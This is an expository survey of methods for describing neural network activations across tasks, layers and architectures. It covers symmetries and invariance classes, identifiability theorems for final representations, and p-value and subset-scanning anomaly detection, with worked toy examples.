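# Describing neural network activations independently of task, layer and architecture

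## Activations, and what a general description of them must do

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output by computing long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. Engineers specify how the network learns, but training determines what its activations represent, so anyone who wants to know what the network has learned needs a way to describe them.

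Researchers have been trying to describe neural network activations for about forty years. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, mentions Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 demonstration that networks can learn to spread a concept over several units, and Jeffrey Elman's 1991 work, which followed the internal state of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. Later researchers inspected single units by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Such a description applies to one network, and often to only one of its layers. A smaller body of work aims at descriptions that still hold when the task, layer or architecture changes, a goal that can mean several different things.

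### A small network

Suppose a network receives pictures made of four pixels, at the right, top, left and bottom of a ring. Exactly one pixel is lit in each picture. The network must output 1 if the lit pixel is at the right or the top, and 0 otherwise.

The network has a layer of two units between its input and output. A unit (also called a neuron or node) multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds the results. Unit 1 has weight 1 for the right pixel, −1 for the left pixel and 0 for the other two. Unit 2 has weight 1 for the top pixel, −1 for the bottom pixel and 0 for the other two. The picture with the right pixel lit gives the activations (1, 0), and the picture with the bottom pixel lit gives (0, −1). An output unit adds the two activations and replaces a negative sum with zero, which produces the correct answer for all four pictures.

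That last step, replacing negatives with zero, is an activation function. Real networks apply one after almost every layer because, as *HOLE* (2025) points out, a stack of layers without one collapses into a single linear transformation. The small network has one only at the output, which keeps the numbers in the middle easy to follow.

"Activation" can mean either the number that one unit outputs for one input or the vector of these numbers for a whole layer. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a layer's representation as the matrix of its activations over a set of inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit. For the small network, this matrix has four rows and two columns. For a large language model, it can have thousands of columns and as many rows as we choose to compute.

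An architecture is the arrangement of layers and connections. A convolutional network slides the same small set of weights across an image. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, keeps a running vector, the residual stream, that each layer reads from and adds to. The architecture does not set the values of the weights. In the small network they are simple enough to choose by hand, but normally a training run finds them by starting from random weights and adjusting them step by step to reduce the errors on a set of examples. A number known as the seed fixes the random choices, so two runs that differ only in their seed usually produce different weights.

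### What a description can depend on

In this literature, "task" can mean either the job a network was trained for or the downstream task, which is what somebody later uses the activations for, such as detecting faked images. Akumu, Cintas and colleagues (2023) mean the downstream task when they call their method in *Efficient Representation of the Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* "task-independent". They contrast it with FakeSpotter, which detects fake content by monitoring units with a threshold calculated from each layer's average activations on training samples. In their view, such a summary is of little use beyond its own task. They instead replace each activation with the share of reference inputs on which the same unit was at least as active, a number that means the same thing whatever the downstream task.

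The layer matters too. *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) presents images generated to activate randomly chosen units of several vision models as strongly as possible. The images look different from layer to layer and from model to model, though such images don't measure how large the differences are. The paper also states that the most useful layer depends on the downstream task.

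Activations are harder to compare across architectures. Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, start from two networks that receive the same inputs. Their activation matrices have the same number of rows but may have different numbers of columns, and no column in one naturally corresponds to a column in the other. Equal widths help little. Swapping units 1 and 2 of the small network, along with their weights, doesn't change what it computes, but a column-by-column comparison would show a large difference.

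The random seed can affect a description at two points, because many methods for describing activations also involve training. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a model that learns to rebuild activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction represents one property of the input, called a feature. A description may therefore change because someone retrained the network, or because someone retrained the autoencoder on activations from the unchanged network. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) discuss the second kind of change in *Position* and regard it as a threat to the whole method.

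Dependence on the inputs is the easiest to overlook. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a transformer that turns sentences into vectors of 768 numbers. They looked for what the sentences that activated a unit most strongly had in common, and the answer depended on where the sentences came from. For unit 221 of the final layer, the top sentences in a collection of questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with dates and reported historical events. In a sample of novels, they described characters taking documents, cards and a walkie-talkie out of bags and pockets.

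Other units behaved like unit 221. Bolukbasi and colleagues had pairs of annotators examine sets of ten sentences, and both annotators saw a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets that came from units, against 4 of 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences. Across four collections of text, they counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit. They explain this partly by the geometry of BERT's activation space. The four collections occupy separate regions of the space, and sentences that lie close together tend to resemble each other, so the sentences that activate a unit most strongly within one collection will probably have something in common. Random directions in the space produced patterns about as often as single units did (27 of 33 sets), which fits this explanation well.

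The numbers are small, and the annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but a larger count in the same paper shows the same pattern. Within any one collection, 23 to 30 per cent of unit-word pairings showed the word becoming steadily more or less frequent as the activation rose. Only 7.4 per cent showed this in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. Some of what a unit responds to is therefore stable, but much less than one dataset would suggest. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) attributes part of the problem to looking only at the strongest activations, which is an unreliable test even on a single dataset.

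Scores that compare whole networks also depend on the inputs. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), the measured similarity of two vision models changed with the images used to compare them. The ranking of model pairs by similarity was more stable, with an average correlation of 0.756 between datasets.

### General methods and general results

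A general method, meaning a procedure that can be run anywhere, is easy to confuse with a general result, meaning a description that holds across networks. Papers that call a technique "model-agnostic" usually claim only that the method is general.

Akumu and colleagues applied one procedure, a histogram of past activations for every unit, to a network that generates paintings, a network that proposes molecules and a convolutional network that recognizes handwritten digits. The procedure is general in that they did not have to redesign it for each network. But the histogram for the seventeenth unit of the painting network gives no information about the seventeenth unit of any other network. For each task they also used the layer that earlier papers had identified as the most discriminating, so the experiments tested generality across tasks and architectures but barely tested it across layers.

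Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) sought general results in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They asked whether networks with the same architecture learn similar representations from different random starting points, whether the layers of different architectures correspond to each other, and how similar the representations learned from different datasets are. Answering these questions requires a general method, but such a method does not guarantee general results, and may well show that two networks have little in common.

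### Three networks that hold the same information

Network A is the small network. Network B is A with its activations rotated by 45 degrees, and network C is A with the first axis stretched tenfold. The activations of all three are below, with B's rounded to two decimals.

| Lit pixel | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (10, 0) |
| Top | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) |
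| Left | (−1, 0) | (−0.71, −0.71) | (−10, 0) |
| Bottom | (0, −1) | (0.71, −0.71) | (0, −1) |

A, B and C can all give the same answers if the output unit's weights are 1 and 1 for A, 0 and 1.41 for B, and 0.1 and 1 for C. B and C also keep all the information in A, since rotating B back by 45 degrees or dividing C's first column by ten recovers A exactly.

We can describe unit 1 by the pictures on which it exceeds 0.5. In A, that is only the picture with the right pixel lit, while in B it is also the picture with the bottom pixel lit. Someone who saw only B might conclude that unit 1 is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, and look for a reason why the network mixes them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same 45-degree rotation in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to warn against this inference. After the rotation, every unit responds to both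 features, but the directions that represent the features are still at right angles, and the mixing comes entirely from the choice of axes.

A description in terms of distances works better for A and B, because in both, opposite pixels are 2 apart and neighbouring pixels are about 1.41 apart. In C, the statement about unit 1 still holds but the description in terms of distances does not, because right and left are 20 apart while top and bottom are still 2 apart.

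Researchers disagree about whether C differs from A in a way that matters. Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that it does not, because the next layer can undo any such stretch, as the output weight of 0.1 does here. Kornblith and colleagues reply that training is sensitive to scale. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, progresses first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, and networks trained from different random starts share their directions of largest variation. A measure unaffected by stretching discards this information. Kornblith and colleagues therefore count A and B as the same representation and C as a different one, and their position seems better supported for trained networks. The toy example cannot settle the disagreement because its three networks were not trained.

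### The criteria

Different groups have proposed different requirements, mostly with one family of methods in mind. Together they come to eight.

- The description applies to any layer and any architecture. Akumu and colleagues compare their method with three earlier ones in a table that has columns for "model-agnostic" and "multi-task", and FakeSpotter earns neither mark.
- It ignores differences that do not matter. For Kornblith and colleagues these are rotations and a uniform change of scale, but not the stretching of single directions.
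- It has a meaningful zero and a common scale. Williams and colleagues require a distance that is zero only for equivalent representations, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, so that two networks close to a third cannot be far from each other.
- It recurs when training is repeated. Song and colleagues ask this of sparse autoencoders: each feature from one run should have a counterpart in the next, up to order and scale.
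- It covers most of what the activations encode. Completeness is part of the ideal that Song and colleagues describe, a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic, and Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, caution that a dictionary can rebuild most of the variation in activations and still miss most of the true features.
- It does better than random controls. Korznikov and colleagues compare trained autoencoders with versions whose parts stay frozen at random values, and Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, call for routine comparison with networks that have never been trained.
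- It names what the network uses. A description may predict correctly when a feature is active, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes, without confirming that the feature has any causal role.
- People can understand it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts this as a requirement that a researcher can inspect an explanation, name it and notice when it behaves unexpectedly.

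Network B shows why a description needs a separate criterion for whether a network uses the information in its activations. Its unit 1 separates right and bottom from top and left without error, so a probe, a small model trained to predict a property from activations, would easily find that distinction. But the output unit gives unit 1 a weight of 0, so changing unit 1's value never changes the network's answer. Barez and colleagues make this point more generally about the probing studies of 2016 to 2019, which found many kinds of information in activations but left open what their presence implies.

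Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim between a feature being present in the activations and the network using it. At the first level, some decoder predicts the feature's value from the activations better than a guess made without them. At the second, a stated type of decoder reads the value to a stated accuracy. The third requires recovering the feature's own direction, and the fourth requires that the network behave as before when a reconstruction replaces its activations. The fifth requires an intervention that changes behaviour through the supposed route, and the sixth requires correct predictions about changes that the description was not fitted to. A higher level does not necessarily include the lower ones, and a researcher may recover a direction exactly without knowing whether the network uses it.

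Meeting one of the eight criteria can also make it harder to meet another. Anyone can understand "the right pixel is lit" as a description of unit 1 in A, but the description no longer holds after a rotation. The table of distances between the four pictures stays the same after the rotation, but it doesn't name any property of a picture. *From Approximation to Emergence* finds a similar tension among three demands, that an explanation be faithful to the computation, legible to people and useful beyond the examples on which it was found. It argues that meeting any two of them is not enough.

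Not everyone accepts the whole list, and recurrence is the most contested requirement. Song and colleagues discuss the objections to it. Some researchers treat the features of a sparse autoencoder as one convenient way among many to divide up the activations, so they see no reason to expect a second run to find the same features. Others worry that insisting on stability will discourage exploration, or distract from the larger mechanisms that features are supposed to help explain. Song and colleagues grant that features from a single run are useful for exploring, but they reply that a claim about safety or causation needs more than that, and that a mechanism pieced together from features is hard to check if the features change with the seed. This seems right for anyone who wants a general result, though the case for recurrence is considerably weaker for someone who only wants to monitor one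 fixed network with one fixed dictionary.

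## What theory says activations can and cannot determine

A general description should ignore differences that do not matter, and theory can identify some of them. If we can change a layer's activations and adjust the weights so that every output of the network stays the same, the network's behaviour gives us no reason to prefer either version. Mathematicians call such a change a symmetry, and a layer's symmetries depend on its architecture.

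### Changes that leave the function intact

The simplest symmetry is a permutation, such as swapping units 1 and 2 of the small network along with their weights. A unit's position in its layer therefore carries no information.

Layers that use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and which the small network applies at its output, have another symmetry. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten multiplies its activation by ten, because ReLU(10z) = 10 ReLU(z). Dividing its outgoing weights by ten then restores the output. The multiplier must be positive, because with a multiplier of −1, units that used to output 3 and 5 would both output 0, and no outgoing weight could recover the difference.

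Rotating a ReLU layer changes the function. Take two inputs for which a layer of two units computes (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) before the ReLU. The ReLU turns these into (0, 1) and (0, 0), so later layers can distinguish the inputs. If we rotate the incoming weights by 45 degrees, the layer computes (−1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41) instead. The ReLU turns both into (0, 0), so no later layer can distinguish the inputs.

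Such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning its architecture treats the axes of individual units differently from other directions. The middle layer of the small network has no activation function and therefore no privileged basis, so networks B and C can give the same answers as A.

The residual stream of a transformer has no privileged basis either, although the layers around it contain many nonlinear steps. Each layer multiplies the stream by a weight matrix before doing anything nonlinear, and multiplies its result by another matrix before adding it back. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that if we rotate the stream, adjusted input weights can cancel the rotation before the nonlinear step, and adjusted output weights can restore it afterwards. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves the same for whole transformer blocks, including attention,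 the step that combines information from different positions in the text. According to *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods for large models, the input embeddings, all the layers and the output layer must share the same rotation, because they all use one stream.

Normalization limits this freedom. Before each layer, a normalization such as RMSNorm divides the stream vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. A rotation does not change a vector's length, so rotating before or after the division gives the same result. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) proves this and notes that it does not hold for invertible matrices in general, so stretching a single direction of the stream would usually change the output. Multiplying the whole stream by one positive number does not change the output, because the division cancels it.

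LayerNorm, another kind of normalization, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how to move this subtraction into neighbouring weights, which leaves an RMSNorm and restores the rotation symmetry. The same method can produce a wider transformer that computes the same function, so the function a network computes does not determine even its number of coordinates.

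The architecture has this symmetry, but training may still favour some axes. Language models are hard to compress partly because of outliers, which are unusually large activations in a few coordinates. *QuaRot* (2024) removes these outliers by rotating the stream, which helps it compress models to four bits per number. Since rotation removes the outliers, they must have lined up with the original axes.

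### Three classes of invariance

Most of the debate about which differences matter concerns three classes of change to a representation matrix R.

| Class | Change to R | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Permutations | Reorder the columns | Each unit's activations, and all distances and angles between inputs |
| Orthogonal maps | Replace R with RQ, where QᵀQ is the identity matrix | Distances and angles between inputs |
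| Invertible linear maps | Replace R with RA, where A is any square matrix with an inverse | Everything that a linear readout can compute from R |

Every permutation is an orthogonal map, and every orthogonal map is an invertible linear map. Orthogonal maps also include rotations and reflections, so an orthogonal map connects networks A and B. An invertible linear map connects A and C, but no orthogonal map does, because orthogonal maps preserve distances and the distances in C differ from those in A.

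A measure is invariant to a class of maps if its score stays the same when we apply any map in the class to either representation. Klabunde and colleagues point out that the measure then cannot distinguish two representations that such a map connects. The larger the class, therefore, the more differences the measure cannot detect.

### The cost of ignoring every linear map

Invariance to all invertible linear maps can make a measure useless. Kornblith and colleagues proved that this happens when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs and the inputs' activation vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

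Suppose we run the four pictures through two networks that each have a layer of four units, and the four activation vectors are linearly independent in both. A linear map can send four independent vectors to any other four, and it is invertible if the new ones are independent too, so an invertible linear map turns the first representation exactly into the second. This is true even if one network is well trained and the other has random weights. Any measure that is unchanged by such maps must therefore give both networks the same score against every third network.

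To prove the result for wider layers, let X and Y be the two representation matrices. Adding suitable rows to each produces square, invertible matrices X′ and Y′, and A = X′⁻¹Y′ then satisfies XA = Y.

Some convolutional networks have layers with more units than their training set has images, so the problem can arise even with a large set of inputs. It is easier to avoid with language models, because their activations have a few thousand coordinates and the available text can supply many more inputs than that. Measures invariant only to orthogonal maps do not have this problem at any width, because they can still distinguish two representations with different distances between inputs.

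A narrower invariance can lead to the opposite error. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used measure, ignores rotations and uniform scaling but not unequal scaling. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that the linear CKA score need not be near 1 even when two networks agree exactly on the one-step function their representations support. Unequal scaling and duplicated or redundant features can all lower the score.

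### When equal outputs determine the final representation

Symmetries show that different activations can produce the same outputs. But *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that, for a large family of models, two models with the same outputs must have the same final representation up to a linear map.

In this family, a network turns the input x into a vector f(x), and each possible output y has its own vector g(y). The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. In a language model, x is the text so far, y is a possible next token (a word or part of a word), and f(x) is the vector just before the last linear layer. Image classifiers have the same form, with one g(y) per class.

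Now take two models, (f₁, g₁) and (f₂, g₂), whose vectors have M coordinates, and suppose that they give the same probabilities for every input. For any two outputs a and b, dividing the probability of a by that of b removes the sum that normalizes the probabilities. Taking logarithms then gives

(g₁(a) − g₁(b))·f₁(x) = (g₂(a) − g₂(b))·f₂(x).

Each pair of outputs supplies one such equation. Choose M pairs, write the differences from the first model as the columns of a matrix L₁, and write those from the second as the columns of L₂. The M equations become

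L₁ᵀf₁(x) = L₂ᵀf₂(x).

If L₁ and L₂ have inverses, then f₁(x) = (L₁ᵀ)⁻¹L₂ᵀf₂(x). The matrix in front of f₂(x) does not depend on x, so a single invertible linear map connects the two representations on all inputs.

For example, let f(x) have two coordinates, and let three outputs have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The log ratios of the second and third outputs' probabilities to the first's are then the two coordinates of f(x). If another model gives the same probabilities with the vectors (0, 0), (0.1, 0) and (0, 1), its first coordinate must be ten times as large, which is how network C differs from network A.

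Roeder and colleagues require L₁ and L₂ to have inverses, which they call the diversity condition. This requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. The language model GPT-2 has more than enough outputs, with about 50,000 tokens and far fewer coordinates. A classifier with ten classes can meet the condition only if its final representation has nine coordinates or fewer, but many such classifiers have hundreds.

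Roeder and colleagues tested the prediction by running about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2. For every pair of models, they measured how well linear maps could align the last hidden layers and three earlier layers. The last layers aligned much better. This result fits the theorem but tests it only loosely, because the models differ in width and do not give identical probabilities. In smaller experiments on image patches, alignment improved with more training, more data and larger networks.

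The theorem relates two learned representations to each other. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) distinguishes this from the usual aim of identifiability theory, which is to relate a learned representation to the true factors behind the data. Two networks' representations could therefore match up to a linear map without either recovering those factors.

The theorem also concerns only the final representation, while most of the activations that researchers want to describe are in earlier layers. Its proof depends on the outputs being a simple function of dot products with f(x). An earlier layer's activations pass through further nonlinear steps before the output, and those steps may be able to undo nonlinear changes as well as linear ones. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*,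 describe the identifiability of intermediate layers as an open problem.

### Next-token predictors with different widths

Two language models often have different widths, and some may not meet the diversity condition. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the theorem that needs neither equal widths nor diversity.

Marconato and colleagues separate the part of f(x) that affects the probabilities, the contributing part, from the part that does not. Suppose f(x) has a third coordinate in which all the vectors g(y) have the same value. The differences between the g vectors are then zero in that coordinate, so the third coordinate of f(x) can be any function of the input without changing the probabilities. They proved that two next-token predictors give the same distribution exactly when suitable invertible linear maps connect the contributing parts of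 their f and g vectors. The contributing parts then have the same number of dimensions in both models, even if the models' widths differ.

Suppose a linear probe on f(x) for a sentence predicts how the model would answer if the question "Is the text written in English?" came next. If this property lies within the contributing parts, then such a probe exists either for all models with the same distribution or for none of them, so its existence depends only on the distribution.

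The theorem gives a weaker guarantee for parallel directions. In language models, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is often parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". The theorem guarantees that this parallelism is preserved only within the contributing part of the space, and large distortions elsewhere could hide it. Yet researchers see parallel lines when they plot the full vectors along the directions in which they vary most. Marconato and colleagues infer that the distortions are small in practice, either because the diversity condition holds or because training tends to produce some of the equivalent models rather than others. If training is the reason, trained networks may have more in common than their outputs require.

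All of this assumes that the models learn exactly the same distribution. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that real models may not, partly because their width limits what they can express.

### Nearly equal outputs are not enough

Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have nearly equal output distributions, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and still have dissimilar representations. KL divergence averages the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, weighting each output by its probability under the first model.

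The proof constructs two models. In the first, all the vectors g(y) have the same length but point in different directions, and each f(x) is closest in angle to the vector of the output it predicts. The second model shuffles the g vectors among the outputs and moves each f(x), keeping its length and its angle to the vector of its predicted output the same. Groups of inputs that are close together in the first model may be far apart in the second, and for some shuffles no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.

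Lengthening all the g vectors makes both models almost certain of the same output for each input, so the KL divergence between them approaches zero. The f vectors do not change. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map connects two representations, never rose above 0.001.

This is compatible with the theorem of Roeder and colleagues, because their proof uses the ratios between all the probabilities, including the tiny ones. When a classifier gives "cat" a probability near 1 for a picture, the ratio between its tiny probabilities for "chair" and "spaceship" hardly affects the KL divergence, but it helps determine where f(x) lies.

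Trained networks can differ in a similar way. Nielsen and colleagues trained a convolutional network with a two-coordinate final representation twice on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one network and between automobiles and horses in the other. The mean canonical correlation between the two representations was 0.55. The KL divergence between the networks' distributions was about 1.1, so the example shows that networks with almost equal performance can have different representations, but not that networks with nearly equal distributions can. It is unclear how often such rearrangements occur in layers of normal width.

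Closeness does carry over under a stricter distance, which Nielsen and colleagues call the log-likelihood variance distance. For each output, it divides both models' log probabilities by a measure of how much they vary across inputs, then measures how much the difference between the two models varies. A similar calculation swaps inputs and outputs. The distance is the largest value from these calculations, apart from two terms with a small weight that compare the amounts of variation. The log probabilities are not weighted by probability, so very unlikely outputs count as much as likely ones.

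If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the two final representations is at most 2Mε, where 0 means that a linear map connects them and 1 is the maximum. The bound is therefore informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two coordinates and about 0.0007 for the 768 coordinates of the smallest GPT-2. The two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them. It does establish which kind of closeness is sufficient for similar representations, but language models would have to agree extremely closely for the bound to be informative.

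On artificial data, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks had smaller distances between their distributions and more similar representations, which is some evidence that the problem lessens with size. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends the theory to representations that agree only within a stated error, and reports such near-agreement in existing pretrained models.

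### Which invariance to choose

These results justify different invariances for different parts of a network.

| Part of the network | Linear changes that can leave the outputs intact |
|---|---|
| Layer with ReLU | Permutations, and a separate positive rescaling of each unit |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Orthogonal maps, and one positive rescaling of the whole stream |
| Final representation, if f can be any function | All invertible linear maps |

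A description of what a network computes should not depend on the changes listed in the row for the layer it describes. Finding one measure that suits every layer is harder. As Kornblith and colleagues note, a measure that is invariant to both orthogonal maps and the rescaling of single units must be invariant to every invertible linear map, because any such map is an orthogonal map followed by a rescaling and another orthogonal map. A measure that is invariant to the symmetries of both ReLU layers and residual streams therefore fails when there are too few inputs. The alternative is to choose an invariance for each kind of layer. The framework of Williams and colleagues allows this for permutations, rotations and linear maps, with a separate distance for each.

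Ignoring more or fewer transformations than a layer's symmetries needs another justification. Kornblith and colleagues justify invariance to orthogonal maps by how networks learn. If the initial weights favour no direction, rotating the activations leaves the distribution of possible training runs unchanged, whereas an arbitrary linear map does not. This holds for plain gradient descent but not for optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight separately. Klabunde and colleagues note that even invariance to rotation discards too much for word representations whose axes have fixed meanings, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark".

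Additional assumptions can also determine particular axes when the outputs do not. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* uses independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose activations are statistically independent. If its assumptions hold, the axes are determined except for their order and signs, rather than only up to a rotation. Sparse autoencoders rely instead on the assumption that only a few features are active at a time.

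## Statistics of single units measured against a background set

The simplest general methods describe a network one unit at a time. An activation of 1.2 means little by itself, because one unit may exceed that value on most inputs and another may never reach it. These methods compare each activation with the same unit's activations on other inputs. The histograms of Akumu and colleagues are one example, and they build on several years of work on detecting unusual inputs.

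### Activations as p-values

The method starts with a background set, a collection of inputs that the researcher regards as normal. The researcher runs the network on all of them and records what each unit outputs. Suppose a unit has N background activations, and b of them are at least as large as its activation on a new input. The p-value of the new activation is

p = (1 + b) / (N + 1).

Suppose a unit's nine background activations are 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6 and 2.5. If it outputs 1.2 on a new input, two background values are at least as large, so p = (1 + 2)/(9 + 1) = 0.3. If it outputs 4, no background value is as large, so p = (1 + 0)/(9 + 1) = 0.1. *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* (2021) adds 1 to the numerator and denominator because the p-value in the second case would otherwise be zero. With N background activations, the smallest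 possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), so a small background set can't show that an activation is very rare.

If new inputs come from the same distribution as the background, every rank is equally likely. A unit's p-values are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, as Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023) explain in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, so a value of 0.05 is equally unusual for every unit. P-values also depend only on the order of a unit's activations, so multiplying those activations by ten doesn't change them. Swapping two units only swaps their p-values, so p-values suit the symmetries of a ReLU layer.

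Akumu and colleagues point out that ties bias p-values upwards, a problem especially after a ReLU, which outputs many exact zeros. In the example, an activation of 0 gets p = 1, as if it were lower than every background value, although three background values equal it. Using a range of p-values avoids the bias. In the example, the range runs from 0.7, which counts only the six larger values, to 1. Rateike and colleagues draw a random number from such a range and use it as the p-value.

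### Searching for groups of unusual units

In a layer of 4,096 units, about 205 will have p-values below 0.05 on a normal input, so a few small p-values are not evidence of an anomaly. Subset scanning instead searches for a set of inputs and a set of units whose p-values are small together. It assumes that an anomaly makes at least some group of activations systematically extreme, as *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* (2020) states explicitly.

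The search scores a group by how many small p-values it contains. If the group has n p-values and the inputs are normal, we expect about nα of them to fall below a threshold α. Rateike and colleagues use a score called Higher Criticism, which compares this with the actual number, n_α:

|n_α − nα| / √(nα(1 − α)).

Ten inputs and 20 units give 200 p-values, of which we expect 10 below 0.05. If 40 are below 0.05, the score is 30/3.08, or about 9.7. If 4 of 20 p-values are below 0.05, the same proportion, the score is only 3.1. Rateike and colleagues try thresholds from 0.05 to 0.5 and keep the highest score.

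Testing every group is impractical, because M inputs alone have 2^M subsets. *Towards creativity characterization of generative models via group-based subset scanning* (2021) explains that, for a fixed set of units and a fixed threshold, only M subsets need to be checked. If the inputs are ranked by their share of small p-values, the best subset always consists of the inputs at the top of the ranking. The algorithm then fixes the chosen inputs, selects the best units in the same way, and alternates until the score stops rising. It can stop at a group that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

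The score is hard to interpret by itself. Its denominator is the standard deviation for independent p-values, but units in the same layer are usually correlated. The search also reports the highest score among many groups. For both reasons, even normal inputs can score well above zero. The score is useful if unusual inputs score higher than normal ones. *Deep Mining* (Speakman et al., 2020) tested this on small photographs with added noise designed to mislead a 20-layer convolutional network. Detection improved as the share of altered photographs in the test set grew, as we would expect if the alterations affected many of the same units.

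### Histograms in place of stored activations

All of this requires keeping every background activation. Akumu and colleagues instead keep only a histogram for each unit, with at most ten bins and a separate bin for any value that makes up more than a tenth of the data. The histogram doesn't record where a background value falls within its bin, so the p-value becomes a range.

For the nine values above, the three zeros get their own bin. Of the other six values, three are in the bin from 0 to 1, two in the bin from 1 to 2, and one in the bin from 2 to 3. The new activation of 1.2 falls in the bin from 1 to 2. One background value lies in a higher bin, and the two in the same bin could be smaller or larger than 1.2. The p-value is therefore between (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2 and (1 + 3)/10 = 0.4. The exact p-value is 0.3.

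The calculation above follows the paper's verbal definition, which differs from its printed formulas. The formulas subtract the counts from N, so they measure how many background values are smaller, and for this example they give a "minimum" of 0.8 and a "maximum" of 0.7. This is probably a notation error, since the histograms performed about as well as raw activations in the experiments.

Akumu and colleagues measured the savings on the painting generator, using 500 background inputs and all 32,768 units of one layer.

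| Method | Memory | Time to build the description |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 834 MB | None |
| Histograms | 570 MB | 34 seconds |
| Smooth curve fitted to each unit's activations | 1,400 MB | About 40 minutes |

In a separate timing test with the full background set, computing p-values took 0.009 seconds with histograms and 0.033 seconds with raw activations. The time for histograms did not grow with the size of the background set.

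The detection tests covered creative paintings, invalid molecules, and images of digits altered to mislead the convolutional classifier. They used 1,000 units for the paintings and the digits and 256 for the molecules. In all three tests, histograms separated normal from unusual inputs about as well as raw activations did. The distributions of p-values were also close, and the largest gap between their cumulative curves averaged 0.04 to 0.06. Akumu and colleagues suggest that discarding the raw activations could also improve privacy, but they did not test this. Their method reduces the storage needed for p-values but does not make the p-values more informative.

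### Layers, tails and backgrounds in language models

Akumu and colleagues barely tested how the choice of layer affects the method, but Rateike and colleagues give some indication. They scanned two language models, BERT and OPT, for signs that a sentence such as "Surrey is a city in Kenya" is false. The background set contained only true sentences. Of the 800 test sentences, 10 per cent were false, so flagging at random would give a precision (the share of flagged sentences that are false) of about 0.10.

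For BERT, precision stayed close to that level at both layers tested. For OPT, scanning separately for unusually high and unusually low activations and combining the results gave a precision of 0.45 at layer 20 and 0.69 at layer 24. The scan found 61 per cent of the false sentences at layer 20 but only 42 per cent at layer 24. Scanning once for activations that were unusual in either direction, and merging the three best groups, gave a precision of only about 0.15 at both layers. A classifier trained on labelled false sentences from other topics reached 0.33 at layer 20 and 0.27 at layer 24. The scan can therefore compete with supervised training, but only with a suitable layer and definition of "unusual", which are difficult to identify without labels.

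The best layer may not be stable either. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) uses a different statistic, the shift in average activations between two groups of exam subjects, to find where in a network the groups differ most. For all five language models, this location varied across three sets of test prompts.

The choice of background matters at least as much. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) scanned the last layer of Llama3-8B-Instruct for units that respond to each of 14 personas, such as an agreeable person or a political conservative. Against a background of statements that the persona would not make, precision was between 0.77 and 1.00. When the background was instead statements by other personas on the same topic, precision fell to 0.63 or lower for nine of the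 14, including agreeableness, where it fell from 0.997 to 0.42. The units that distinguish agreeable from disagreeable statements seem to be of little use for distinguishing agreeable personas from others, such as conscientious ones.

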